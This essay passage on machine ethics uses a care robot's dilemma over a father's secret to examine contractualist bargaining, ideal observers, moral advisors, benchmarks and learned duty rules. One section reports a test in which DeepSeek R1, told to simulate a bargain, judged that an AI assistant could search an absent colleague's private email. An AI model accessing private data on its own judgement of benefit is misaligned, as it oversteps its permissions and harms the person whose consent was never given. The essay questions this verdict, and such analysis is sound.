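Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose this as a goal for AI systems. They measure how good an arrangement $x$ is for everyone by its *Nash product*, after the mathematician John Nash:

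$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s gain over what they would have without cooperation, and the formula multiplies the gains of all $N$ people. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so the best arrangement has to benefit everyone.

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, a theory of how people make moral judgements, Levine, Chater and colleagues show how maximising the Nash product differs from maximising total gains. Two people have to share ten tokens, each worth one dollar to the first person and two dollars to the second. The total is largest, at 20 dollars, if the second person gets everything, but the first would not agree to that. If the first person gets $t$ tokens, the Nash product, which is the two people's gains multiplied together, is $t \times 2(10-t)$. This is largest when $t$ is 5, which gives the first person 5 dollars and the second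 10, a smaller total that both could accept.

Suppose the care robot can keep the secret, tell only the doctor, or tell the daughter a limited fact, such as that the tablets are making her father dizzy. The baseline is that the family removes the robot. The gains below are invented, and a real robot would have to estimate them from what the father and daughter say and do.

| Option | Father's gain | Daughter's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
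|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Tell only the doctor | 8 | 3 | 11 | **24** | 3 |
| Tell the daughter a limited fact | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

Keeping the secret has the largest sum, telling the doctor has the largest product, and telling the daughter is best for whoever gains least. (Rawls's own rule compares how well off people end up, not how much they gain, so the last column simplifies it.) The robot could know every fact and predict every feeling perfectly and still not know which of the three to choose.

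The three rules are more closely related than they look. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, point out that they belong to one family, which economists usually write as

$$W_\alpha(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta u_i(x)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much inequality matters. When it is 0, the formula is the sum. At 1 the formula is undefined, but a logarithm takes its place and ranks the options as the Nash product does. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the smallest gain counts. With the numbers above, the robot should keep the secret if $\alpha$ is below about 0.4, tell the doctor if it is between 0.4 and 2.9, and tell the daughter if it is higher. Someone who cares moderately about inequality can therefore conclude that the robot should tell the doctor without choosing a very precise value of $\alpha$.

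Moore and colleagues also tested which rule people follow. They asked Americans to imagine that their local health department was choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 |
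| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 |

Proposal two has the largest sum, and proposal three has by far the largest product. Participants had to choose the "best compromise". In scenarios where the sum and the product disagreed, 116 of 216 answers followed the product and 37 followed the sum. The preference for the product grew to 165 answers against 26 when participants also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area. People also preferred the product to the rule based only on the worst-off group.

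This is fairly good evidence about what Americans consider a fair compromise. But the word "compromise" may have encouraged people to look for a proposal that gave every group something, and they might have answered differently if asked for the best policy. Many participants also struggled when they saw only the numbers. Without charts, when both rules favored the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers picked it.

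The choice of rule matters more often in some sets of cases than in others. The sum and the product disagreed in about 17% of Moore and colleagues' randomly generated scenarios, but in only 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine experiment.

### Virtual bargaining

Contractualists would ideally have the people affected negotiate. The robot can't arrange that without revealing the secret, but it can simulate the negotiation, which psychologists call *virtual bargaining*. It lists the people affected and the possible arrangements, estimates what each person would accept, and predicts which arrangement they would agree on.

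People also judge some actions by whether the person affected would agree to them. Levine, Chater and colleagues give the example of someone who is hungry and knows that a co-worker keeps granola bars in her desk. Whether it is all right to take one depends largely on what she would say if asked. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient similarly presume that the patient would consent. Levine, Chater and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants considered someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was away and could not be contacted. Participants' judgements depended on whether the neighbour's share of the money would be large enough for the neighbour to agree. Explanations based on property rules or total welfare fitted the judgements less well.

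Simulating a negotiation takes more work than following a rule, and often the rule gives the same answer. *Resource-rational contractualism* therefore treats rules, universalization and virtual bargaining as different ways of approximating the ideal agreement, some cheaper and some more accurate. Levine, Franklin and colleagues would have a machine choose its method of reasoning by the expected mutual benefit minus the cost:

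$$\max_{m \in M} \; E\left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

$M$ is the set of available methods, $x_m$ is the arrangement that method $m$ leads to, and $C$ is the burden of using that method, including computing time and the trouble of asking people questions. $E$ denotes an expected value, because the machine is unsure what people would gain.

Suppose the robot has a rule of keeping a clear-headed patient's secrets. Following the rule takes 1 unit of effort and leads to a Nash product of 12, for a net value of 11. Virtual bargaining takes 5 units and leads the robot to tell the doctor, which has a Nash product of 24 and a net value of 19, so the robot should bargain. If bargaining took 15 units, its net value would be only 9 and the robot should follow the rule.

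The robot has to estimate all this before it bargains, but the benefit depends on the bargain's outcome. In their experiment, Levine, Franklin and colleagues used a rough guide that told models to bargain if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to follow a rule.

The experiment used DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. The researchers developed their prompts on 130 cases about a man called Hank, whose neighbour is away. In a hard case, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to replace one of the neighbour's flowers with a plastic one. In an easy case, the stranger offers him ten cents to pour concrete down the drains. The main test had 120 easy and 120 hard cases about AI agents. In the hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the easy cases, breaking the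 rule would do a lot of harm for a small benefit to one party.

| Instructions to the model | Easy cases | Hard cases | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Noticeably worse | Very short |
| Follow the obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Short |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose between rules and bargaining | Nearly perfect | High accuracy | In between |

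The last approach helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. The results show that models can simulate a bargain when told to and can save effort by doing so selectively.

These results are much weaker evidence that bargaining leads to correct verdicts. The researchers marked an answer as correct if it matched what the parties would agree to for their mutual benefit. The bargaining prompt told the models to treat that agreement as the moral answer and to ignore their other ideas about morality, including rights. A high score therefore mostly shows that the models followed the instructions. Breaking the rule was also the correct answer in every hard case and in none of the easy ones, so a model that simply broke rules whenever the benefits were large would have scored just as well.

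Some of the answers are also debatable. In one case, an AI assistant could save a product launch by searching the private email archive of Chloe, a colleague who can't be reached. The launch would earn the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and guarantee everyone's job for two years, including Chloe's. DeepSeek R1 refused when it followed rules or answered yes or no. When it simulated a bargain, it concluded that Chloe would probably consent, and the researchers counted that as correct. Chloe might well agree, but she might also think the decision was hers to make. The Hank cases have a similar problem. His neighbour would surely give up a flower for a share of a million dollars, but nothing in the story requires Hank to share it.

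A simulated agreement is only as good as the machine's model of the people in it. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that human negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it. A machine working for one of the parties could easily make the same mistake, particularly if most of its information comes from that party.

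Bargaining has an advantage over ranking a fixed list of options because the parties can think of new ones. Cox, who wants machines to learn from professional mediators, thinks most of the value comes from these new options. Levine, Franklin and colleagues also ask in their prompt for creative solutions that the story doesn't mention. In the father's case, an obvious one is to ask the doctor for a tablet that doesn't make the father dizzy. He might take it willingly, which would leave little to keep secret.

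### What someone has to decide first

Before a machine can compute a fair arrangement, someone has to choose a fairness rule, a baseline, a scale for comparing people's gains and a list of who counts. Each choice can change the verdict. The table below starts from the robot's original numbers and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Largest sum | Largest product | Best for whoever gains least |
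|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep the secret | Tell the doctor | Tell the daughter |
| Without an agreement, the father goes back to the nursing home, which is 20 points worse for him than losing the robot | Keep the secret | Tell the daughter | Tell the daughter |
| The daughter's gains count three times as much | Tell the doctor | Tell the doctor | Tell the doctor |
| The doctor counts too, with gains of 3, 1 and 3 from the three options | Keep the secret | Tell the daughter | Tell the daughter |

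Contractualists disagree about which formula to use. *Bounded Morality* (2026) represents contractualism by the welfare of the worst-off person over time, while Levine, Franklin and colleagues use the Nash product. Mullen and Bauman add that people share equally in some settings, by need in others, and by what each person put in in still others. Sharing by contribution would favour the daughter, because she pays for the robot.

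A contractualist can reply that different bargaining rules often lead to the same choice. Another well-known rule favors the option that comes closest to giving each party the same fraction of the most they could have gained. The father could have gained at most 12 and the daughter at most 4, so telling the doctor gives him two-thirds of his maximum and her three-quarters of hers. This is much more even than the other options, so the rule leads to the same choice as the Nash product. Where the rules lead to different choices, the contractualist can say that people should also agree on which rule to use. That seems reasonable for a family or a hospital, but they would need a fair way to reach that agreement too, so at some point someone has to accept a rule without deriving it from a bargain.

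The nursing home makes the father more desperate for a deal. His gains from the three options rise to 32, 28 and 24, because almost anything is better than going back, and the Nash product is now highest for telling his daughter. He loses his privacy because his baseline, what he gets without a deal, is worse. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. A worker with no better option may accept terrible pay and conditions, and bargaining theory predicts a deal that favours the employer, but many people think this is wrong. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that when the parties are unequal, a theory of moral judgement needs principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

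The philosopher David Gauthier offered a way to exclude such pressure. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, summarises his view as requiring the parties to bargain from positions "they attained without disadvantaging others". If the daughter could get him back into the home only by bullying him, that threat wouldn't count, and the baseline would go back to losing the robot. Levine, Chater and colleagues suggest another reply, bargaining over general rules for the whole society. People who might be the stronger party in one dispute and the weaker in the next would have reason to protect the weak.

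Both replies help, but Gauthier's requires the machine to know what counts as disadvantaging someone. If the daughter merely stopped paying for the robot, the machine would have to decide whether she was disadvantaging her father or withdrawing a gift. It would have to make that moral judgement before it could set the baseline.

A gain of 4 for the daughter and a gain of 4 for her father are equal only if the two scales match, and there is no obvious way to check that they do. The contractualist can reply that multiplying all of one person's gains by the same number multiplies every Nash product by that number, so the ranking stays the same. If the daughter's gains count three times as much, the products rise from 12, 24 and 16 to 36, 72 and 48, and telling the doctor still comes first. The same rescaling changes the answer under both the sum and the worst-off rule.

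The formula for choosing a method loses this advantage because it subtracts a cost from the product. When the cost of virtual bargaining was 15, the robot did better by following its rule, with a net value of 11 against 9. Doubling the daughter's gains, which changes only the units, makes the figures 23 for the rule and 33 for bargaining, so the robot should bargain. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as only one way of expressing their idea, and a better version could probably avoid this problem, but as it stands the robot still needs a scale for measuring gains to choose between methods.

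The result depends on whose gains are counted. The doctor's gains in the table are based on the assumption that he benefits from the robot but finds its calls a nuisance. Including him is enough to change the option with the highest Nash product from telling the doctor to telling the daughter. Sparing the doctor a nuisance seems like a poor reason to give up the father's privacy.

T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism handles this better, because it asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle and doesn't treat every gain or loss as something to bargain with. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which turns Scanlon's theory into a procedure for comparing arguments, requires objections to be personal (about someone's own interests), individual (not strengthened by adding up many people's smaller complaints) and generic (based on reasons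 that anyone in that position would have). The doctor's complaint passes all three tests, but it is weak, since taking such calls is part of his job. The father's objection to losing his privacy is much stronger. This version is more plausible partly because it leaves more to judgement, since the machine would still have to decide how strong each objection is.

Some of those affected can't bargain or object. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble explaining people's moral judgements about animals and future generations, who have nothing to offer in a negotiation. Scanlon suggested that a trustee could object on behalf of those who can't speak for themselves. The father might need a trustee too if he became badly confused, although most people would choose his daughter.

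## Having all the facts and seeing which ones matter

The proposal also assumes that the machine has all the facts. Philosophers have imagined a judge in that position since at least the eighteenth century, when Adam Smith described an impartial spectator. The best-known modern version is in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), by the American philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth defined calling an act right as saying that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, for instance by approving of it. If he was right, a machine that could predict the observer's reaction could reach the correct verdict.

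### Firth's observer, trait by trait

Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, including the father's blood pressure, what the daughter told a friend about him last night, and what will happen if the robot rings her. The facts have to be non-ethical because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

The observer is also omnipercipient, meaning it can picture all of this information and use it at once. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes Firth's reason for this requirement, which is that people often treat strangers badly because they can't vividly imagine strangers' joys and sorrows. So the observer has to imagine the father's three months in a home he hated as vividly as it imagines his daughter's worry, rather than just know that he spent them there.

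The observer is disinterested, so it doesn't favour anyone just because of who they are. It is dispassionate, and it is consistent in that it reacts the same way to the same facts. In all other respects it is normal, meaning like an average human being. Firth admitted that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

A machine can model feelings and still be dispassionate, because being dispassionate concerns the observer's own feelings. Modelling other people's feelings is part of being omnipercipient. It is less clear how much feeling Firth meant to exclude. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, take him to mean that emotions, including love and compassion, don't affect the observer at all. Firth's own remarks are milder. He thought it would be no logical mistake to give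 the observer these virtues, but he left them out because he doubted that they make anyone a better judge. He thought judges benefit instead from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to come with them. His observer also has to react to what it sees, and the philosopher Richard Brandt took that to include a feeling of approval. Firth therefore more plausibly meant that passion must not distort the observer's judgement, not that the observer feels nothing. Jonathan Harrison, an early critic, disagreed even with that and preferred Smith's spectator, whose sympathy does stir its passions.

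Claude's emotion vectors affect its choices, so a language model may not be dispassionate even though it is a machine. A model's builders could check by describing the father's refusal twice with the same facts, once in anguished language and once in flat language, and comparing the verdicts.

### Whether ideal observers would agree

Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, so it works only if all ideal observers would react alike. If one approved of the robot's silence and another disapproved, the silence would be neither right nor wrong. Brandt, who debated the theory with Firth in the 1950s, defended a relativist version of it. In *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, Taliaferro (2005) reports that later writers were still divided. Thomas Carson's version allowed for disagreement between ideal observers, while Taliaferro himself had argued that there was no reason to expect any.

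The fairness rules give some reason to expect ideal observers to disagree. Two observers could know everything about the father and the daughter, imagine both lives vividly and favour neither person, yet one might want the largest total gain and the other the largest Nash product. None of the six traits gives an observer a reason to prefer either rule. A defender can say that anyone who really took in all the facts would prefer the same rule, and nobody can disprove this. But the observer is supposed to be otherwise normal, and normal people differ on this sort of question.

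Carson pointed out that the theory could still hold if ideal observers all agreed on some moral questions but not on others. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, finds a similar structure in Smith. A society's own impartial spectator corrects for misinformation and self-interest but may keep that society's prejudices. A universal spectator counts everyone whom an act affects, so it rules out slavery and genocide, but it can accept that Russia and France have different standards of politeness. Societies could reasonably differ on how much a grown-up daughter may know about her father's health.

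Ben-Moshe also objects that Firth's observer is too ideal to be useful, because people have no obvious way of knowing how a nearly divine mind would react and no obvious reason to care. Campbell quotes a related point by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who argued that people would disagree about the observer's reactions just as much as they already disagree about the effects of actions. Ben-Moshe instead builds the observer out of ordinary experience, as Smith did. People learn to see themselves through others' eyes, notice that some onlookers are misinformed or have something to gain, and so learn to imagine a better onlooker. This version is a more practical target for a machine because it starts from reactions that researchers can observe.

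Others object that the theory is circular in a less obvious way, because impartiality is already a moral ideal. Taliaferro replies that philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is morally desirable, so it can't be an obvious moral ideal. This doesn't help much, since a disputed ideal is still an ideal. The daughter may think she owes her father more than she owes a stranger, and a programmer who makes the machine disinterested has sided against her. The objection does less damage to the proposal than to Firth's theory, because the proposal explicitly includes fairness and isn't meant to define morality without moral terms.

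The proposal can also rest on the claim that an ideal observer's reaction is good evidence of what is right, which is weaker than Firth's claim. Taliaferro gives a reason to accept at least this weaker claim. It would be very odd for the daughter to condemn the robot's silence while believing that she would approve of it if she were impartial, knew more and understood how everyone felt.

### An advisor that works from its user's values

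Firth could give his ideal observer every fact because the observer was imaginary. A real machine has to select facts, so it needs a standard of relevance. Firth deliberately didn't provide one, because a rule about which facts are morally relevant would already contain a view about what makes acts right, which was what he was trying to define.

Giubilini and Savulescu imagine an artificial moral advisor, software that gathers information and recommends whatever best fits the user's own principles. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin, and the advisor would find out. Most people can't state their principles precisely, so the advisor would ask them about particular situations, work out rules from their answers and apply those rules later.

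Its advice therefore always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so unlike the verdicts of Firth's observer, it isn't meant to hold for everyone. The advisor is disinterested unless the user tells it to favour somebody. It is consistent in that the same principles and facts produce the same advice. It isn't a normal human being, but Giubilini and Savulescu think its user supplies the human part. To keep the advisor from helping psychopaths act on their principles, experts would add basic limits, such as a ban on recommending killing or stealing. In the rare cases where killing is justified, people would have to decide without the advisor.

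They expect it to give some unwelcome advice. A utilitarian might learn that her principles require her to give away half her income. She could decide to give only a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. Either way, the advice would have made her compare her principles with her judgements about cases, as reflective equilibrium requires.

Giubilini and Savulescu also respond to the complaint that a dispassionate advisor leaves out something essential to morality. They argue that emotions help moral judgement by standing in for calculations that people have no time to make, and by drawing attention to what matters, as disgust may do when someone is drunk in public. But emotions do both unreliably, since some people are also disgusted by homosexuality. Software, they say, could do the calculations properly and point out the relevant features itself. They concede that it couldn't supply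 the feeling of approval with which, on some theories, a person accepts the advice.

Pointing out the relevant features is harder than they suggest. The advisor is supposed to do it by the user's own standards, but these are usually too general. If the father tells it that he values his independence, that doesn't settle whether his independence is at stake when he misses a tablet.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that people don't have a stable set of values to give the machine. What people judge permissible changes with how a case is framed, and watching a video of George Floyd's murder may change their priorities. People are also never free of bias, so they never get a chance to enter their true values. Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that the advisor is meant to reduce such inconsistency. Liu and colleagues answer that the flexibility is often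 useful, because people need to respond to new situations. Both points seem right, since some changes of mind are learning and others are noise, but the advisor would need more than the user's own values to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues thought that tracking a person's priorities across situations might take artificial general intelligence. A current language model can prompt the person for their priorities each time, though it still needs a way to choose which answer to trust.

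A more basic difficulty for the care robot is that its two users want opposite things. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share the software with a partner, so that it remembers, for example, that the partner is vegetarian when it books a restaurant. That works when the users' values are compatible, but otherwise the robot still has to look for a fair compromise.

### Correcting people's judgements

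*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) recounts a transplant surgeon's story of being woken at three in the morning because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want software that could tell him what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial.

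Their model for this is an argument by Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1976 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The prediction was about what people would think without a particular source of error, and researchers tested it that same year and confirmed it. To make similar predictions about kidneys, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose these steps:

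1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Clarify the answers, merge duplicates, and add features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Have new participants check the list.
4. Ask people to choose between two imaginary patients when the features conflict, or to flip a coin.
5. Use machine learning to build a model of each person's choices that shows which features drive them.
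6. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In early surveys, most participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count. Almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should count. Participants were divided over mental health, criminal records and the number of people who depend on the patient.

Even ten features that a patient either has or lacks make 1,024 possible patients and more than half a million pairs to compare, so researchers can ask about only a small, well-chosen fraction. Letting people flip a coin helps, because those who choose to flip it show which differences they consider too small to matter.

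The last step is what brings the model closer to an ideal observer.

| Source of error | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give people different amounts of information and see whether their choices change |
| Confusion | Show three, six or nine features of each patient and see whether the weight on any one of them jumps |
| Bias | Hide features that people agree should not count, then check whether, for example, black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney |

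Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections. Hiding a feature such as race or wealth is also not enough to remove its influence, because a patient's postcode can reveal a lot about both.

The method's main attraction is that it corrects people by standards they already accept, since nearly everyone agrees that confusion and ignorance make a judgement worse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also make only a modest claim for it. They don't say that the model's answer would be true, and the surgeon would still decide. If the model disagreed with him, he would have a reason to think again.

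But someone has to decide which changes of mind are corrections. Suppose people learn that a patient has a conviction for violence and then give the kidney to someone else. They may be better informed, or they may have become prejudiced. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would ask whether the participants themselves think the conviction is relevant, but the participants disagreed about this. The authors also admit that it can be hard to tell whether people are confused or a feature really does matter more in some contexts. Having five children might count in a patient's favour, for example, but not if he has abused them.

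### One morning, several true descriptions

Kidney allocation suits this method because a hospital can describe every patient in the same terms. Nobody gives the care robot a description of the father's morning. It has to produce its own, and it could choose any of these:

- A patient missed a second dose of heart medicine.
- A clear-headed adult refused a treatment because of its side effects.
- A frightened man asked a machine to help him hide something from his daughter.

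All three descriptions are true, so more facts about the morning won't show which one to use. Yet the first is a reason to call someone, the second is a reason to leave him alone, and the third makes the robot an accomplice. Liu and colleagues argue that any mental representation of an event is simpler than the event itself, and that no objective standard makes one representation better than the rest.

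That goes too far if it means that no description is better than another. The first one leaves out the father's reasons and the second leaves out his daughter, and a robot could discover this by writing several descriptions and checking whether its verdict changed. It could then combine them. The combined description would be better than any of the three, but it would still omit almost everything about the morning, and the robot would have to judge that the omissions didn't matter. (Whether any set of rules could make that judgement is a separate dispute.)

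A language model is trained on an enormous number of stories and arguments in which people mention what they think is important, so it may have learned to pick out the same things without needing an explicit rule.

### Testing whether models notice what matters

Most tests of moral reasoning can't show whether a model has learned to tell which facts matter, because the people who write the test cases have already picked them out. Kilov and colleagues call this *pre-highlighting*. The writer keeps the morally important details and leaves out irrelevant ones, such as the weather and the furniture. Words such as "steal" and "lie" signal what is at stake, and a closing question tells the reader that there is a dilemma. Even without those clues, readers assume that the details they are given are relevant. Almost every detail bears on the answer in one typical case, where Margaret wonders whether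 to make a surprise visit to her mother, who lives in a nursing home an hour away and hasn't seen her for a year.

Kilov and colleagues also object that most tests score verdicts and ignore the reasoning, so a model can do well by predicting what people will say. By comparison, they argue, a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, so it wouldn't be good at mathematics. They add that few tests check whether a model can identify when it needs more information before it judges.

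They therefore scored five abilities separately: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why each matters, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and spotting what further information would help.

Their first experiment used twelve ready-made scenarios from four existing collections. Six language models answered them, and so did 22 members of the public, who took three scenarios each. The researchers used each model's first answer and the best human answer to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five abilities. A standard statistical model turned these choices into a score $\beta$ for each contestant, such that

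$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The human answers have a score of zero. A model with a score of 0.33 would therefore beat them about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used twelve new scenarios, which the models could not have seen in training. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. They also included answers by professional moral philosophers, and 586 people judged the answers. Where the difference was statistically significant, the table shows the chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the human one, calculated from the scores for identifying relevant features.

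| Model | Ready-made scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

The results for weighing the features were similar. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude did better than people on the ready-made scenarios. On the new ones, no model did better than people, and Claude and Gemini did worse. In both experiments, the models were about as good as people at explaining why features matter and reaching a conclusion, except that GPT-4o and Llama did slightly better on the ready-made scenarios. Four models were better than people at spotting missing information in the ready-made scenarios, but only Gemini did better in the new ones.

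The models seemed to reason adequately about whatever they had noticed, but several were worse than people at noticing. The differences are fairly small, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several. The new scenarios also differed from the old ones in more than their lack of highlighting. The models may have seen the old ones in training, and different people wrote and judged the human answers for the two sets. A cleaner test would present the same scenario with and without the clutter.

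It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise a good answer. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five abilities. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters, or perhaps the judges, who were members of the public, missed what the philosophers noticed. Kilov and colleagues add that differences in writing style may have influenced the judges' choices.

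The version that Kilov and colleagues published in July 2026 reports the same two experiments. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The criticism of ready-made scenarios applies equally to newer models, because a high score on tidy cases wouldn't show how well a model handles untidy ones.

### What the robot would have on file

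A care robot's records would be messier than any of these scenarios and would leave things out. Suppose all of the following is true of the father and his daughter.

| Subject | In the robot's record | Nobody thought to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet | He refused it at 8:05 on two mornings | He put it back in the box and didn't throw it away |
| The dizziness | He mentioned it twice | It started when he stopped eating breakfast |
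| The daughter | She rings every evening at seven | She still keeps the nursing home's brochure beside her phone |
| The secret | His exact words | He checked the calendar first, because she is visiting on Saturday |
| The house | The temperature of every room | The rug he tripped over two years ago is back in the hall |

Each fact in the last column could change the verdict. If he is dizzy because he takes the tablet on an empty stomach, he may need breakfast more than he needs anyone to keep his secret. The brochure makes his fear of being sent away more reasonable. If he was checking how long he had before Saturday because he means to tell his daughter himself, the case for keeping quiet until then is much stronger. But breakfasts, brochures and rugs are irrelevant to most secrets, so a designer listing what care robots should record would have had no reason to include them.

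Firth's observer knows everything without having to watch anyone, but the robot would have to record people to get its facts. Cameras and microphones could capture nearly everything that happens in the father's house, including his meals and phone calls, and a language model could search the recordings for what matters. To learn about the brochure, the robot would also need a camera in his daughter's home. The father's privacy is one of the things the robot is supposed to weigh, and the recording would take most of it away before the robot started weighing. The robot therefore has to make an ethical decision about how much it may find out before it knows whether the information will matter.

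Asking him is less intrusive. The robot could ask when the dizziness started, whether he has told his doctor, and what he thinks his daughter would do if she knew. But it would ask about breakfast only if it suspected that breakfast might matter.

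## Combining the considerations into one verdict

Even if the robot thinks to ask about breakfast and learns everything else it needs, it may still not know what to do, because the considerations conflict. Kindness to the father favours silence. Honesty counts against it, because his daughter rings every evening and may ask the robot outright whether he has taken his tablet. The Nash product favoured telling the doctor, and respect for the father's choice rules out telling his daughter.

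A machine could try to convert all these considerations into one quantity and add them up. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought of ethics as a kind of arithmetic. A program that follows him multiplies the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then adds up the results. The numbers below are invented, with intensity on a scale from −2 to 2.

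| | Call the daughter | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Father | −2 × 10 days × 90% = −18 | 1 × 10 days × 100% = 10 |
| Daughter | 1 × 10 days × 100% = 10 | −2 × 20 days × 20% = −8 |
| Total | −8 | 2 |

On these numbers the robot should keep quiet. But if the chance that the daughter finds out were 60% instead of 20%, silence would score −14 and the robot should call. The robot would therefore owe her honesty only when it was likely to get caught, and most people think honesty requires more than that.

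A ranked list of principles, like the one Badger's students wrote, avoids the arithmetic, but the first principle always overrides the rest. If privacy comes first, the robot stays silent while the father dies, and if health comes first, it calls his daughter over a single tablet.

### Duties that can give way

The philosopher W. D. Ross suggested in 1930 that people have several duties, none of which is absolute. A *prima facie duty* holds unless a weightier duty in the same case overrides it. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give an example. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend whose car has broken down rings to ask for a lift, and reminds you that you owe her a favour. You have duties to keep your promise, to help your parents and your friend, and to return the favour, but you can't fulfil them all.

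Ross had no rule for deciding which duty should win, and thought people had to use their intuition. Anderson and Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, point out that this doesn't help a machine. They don't think it is good enough for people either, because people may have different intuitions about a case, or none, and tend to stress whichever duty suits them.

### Learning the missing rule from experts

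They had a program work out the rule from cases that experts had already settled. They started with one kind of dilemma. A doctor has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the doctor can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The doctor has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, and do good. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

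In one of their cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences. The drug would probably prevent complications, but these are unlikely to be severe.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Avoid harm | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Do good | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Adding up the columns gives 0 for accepting the refusal and 1 for trying again, which favours trying again. But according to Anderson and Anderson, medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

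The scale allows 18 cases of this kind, which fits two levels of autonomy multiplied by three of harm and three of lost benefit. The correct answers came from a 1989 discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the program received four of them.

The program used *inductive logic programming*, a type of machine learning that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The positive examples were the four cases with the better action listed first, and the negative examples were the same cases with the actions reversed. The program started with the much too broad rule that any action is preferable to any other. It then added conditions about how far apart the two actions' scores had to be, until the rule fitted all eight examples.

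The result was that a doctor should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. With the scores above, and writing $\Delta$ for the score of trying again minus the score of accepting, this means

$$\Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(\Delta_{\text{harm}} \ge 2 \;\text{ or }\; \Delta_{\text{good}} \ge 4\big)$$

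The rule gave the right answer in the other 14 cases, which is a small success. The doctor should try again in only 7 of the 18 cases, so a program that always accepted the refusal would have got 11 right.

No set of fixed weights for the duties would give the same 18 answers as the rule. Under the rule, even a small harm justifies trying again when a decision isn't fully autonomous, so a point of harm would have to weigh more than a point of autonomy. But then a severe harm would outweigh a fully autonomous decision, which never happens under the rule.

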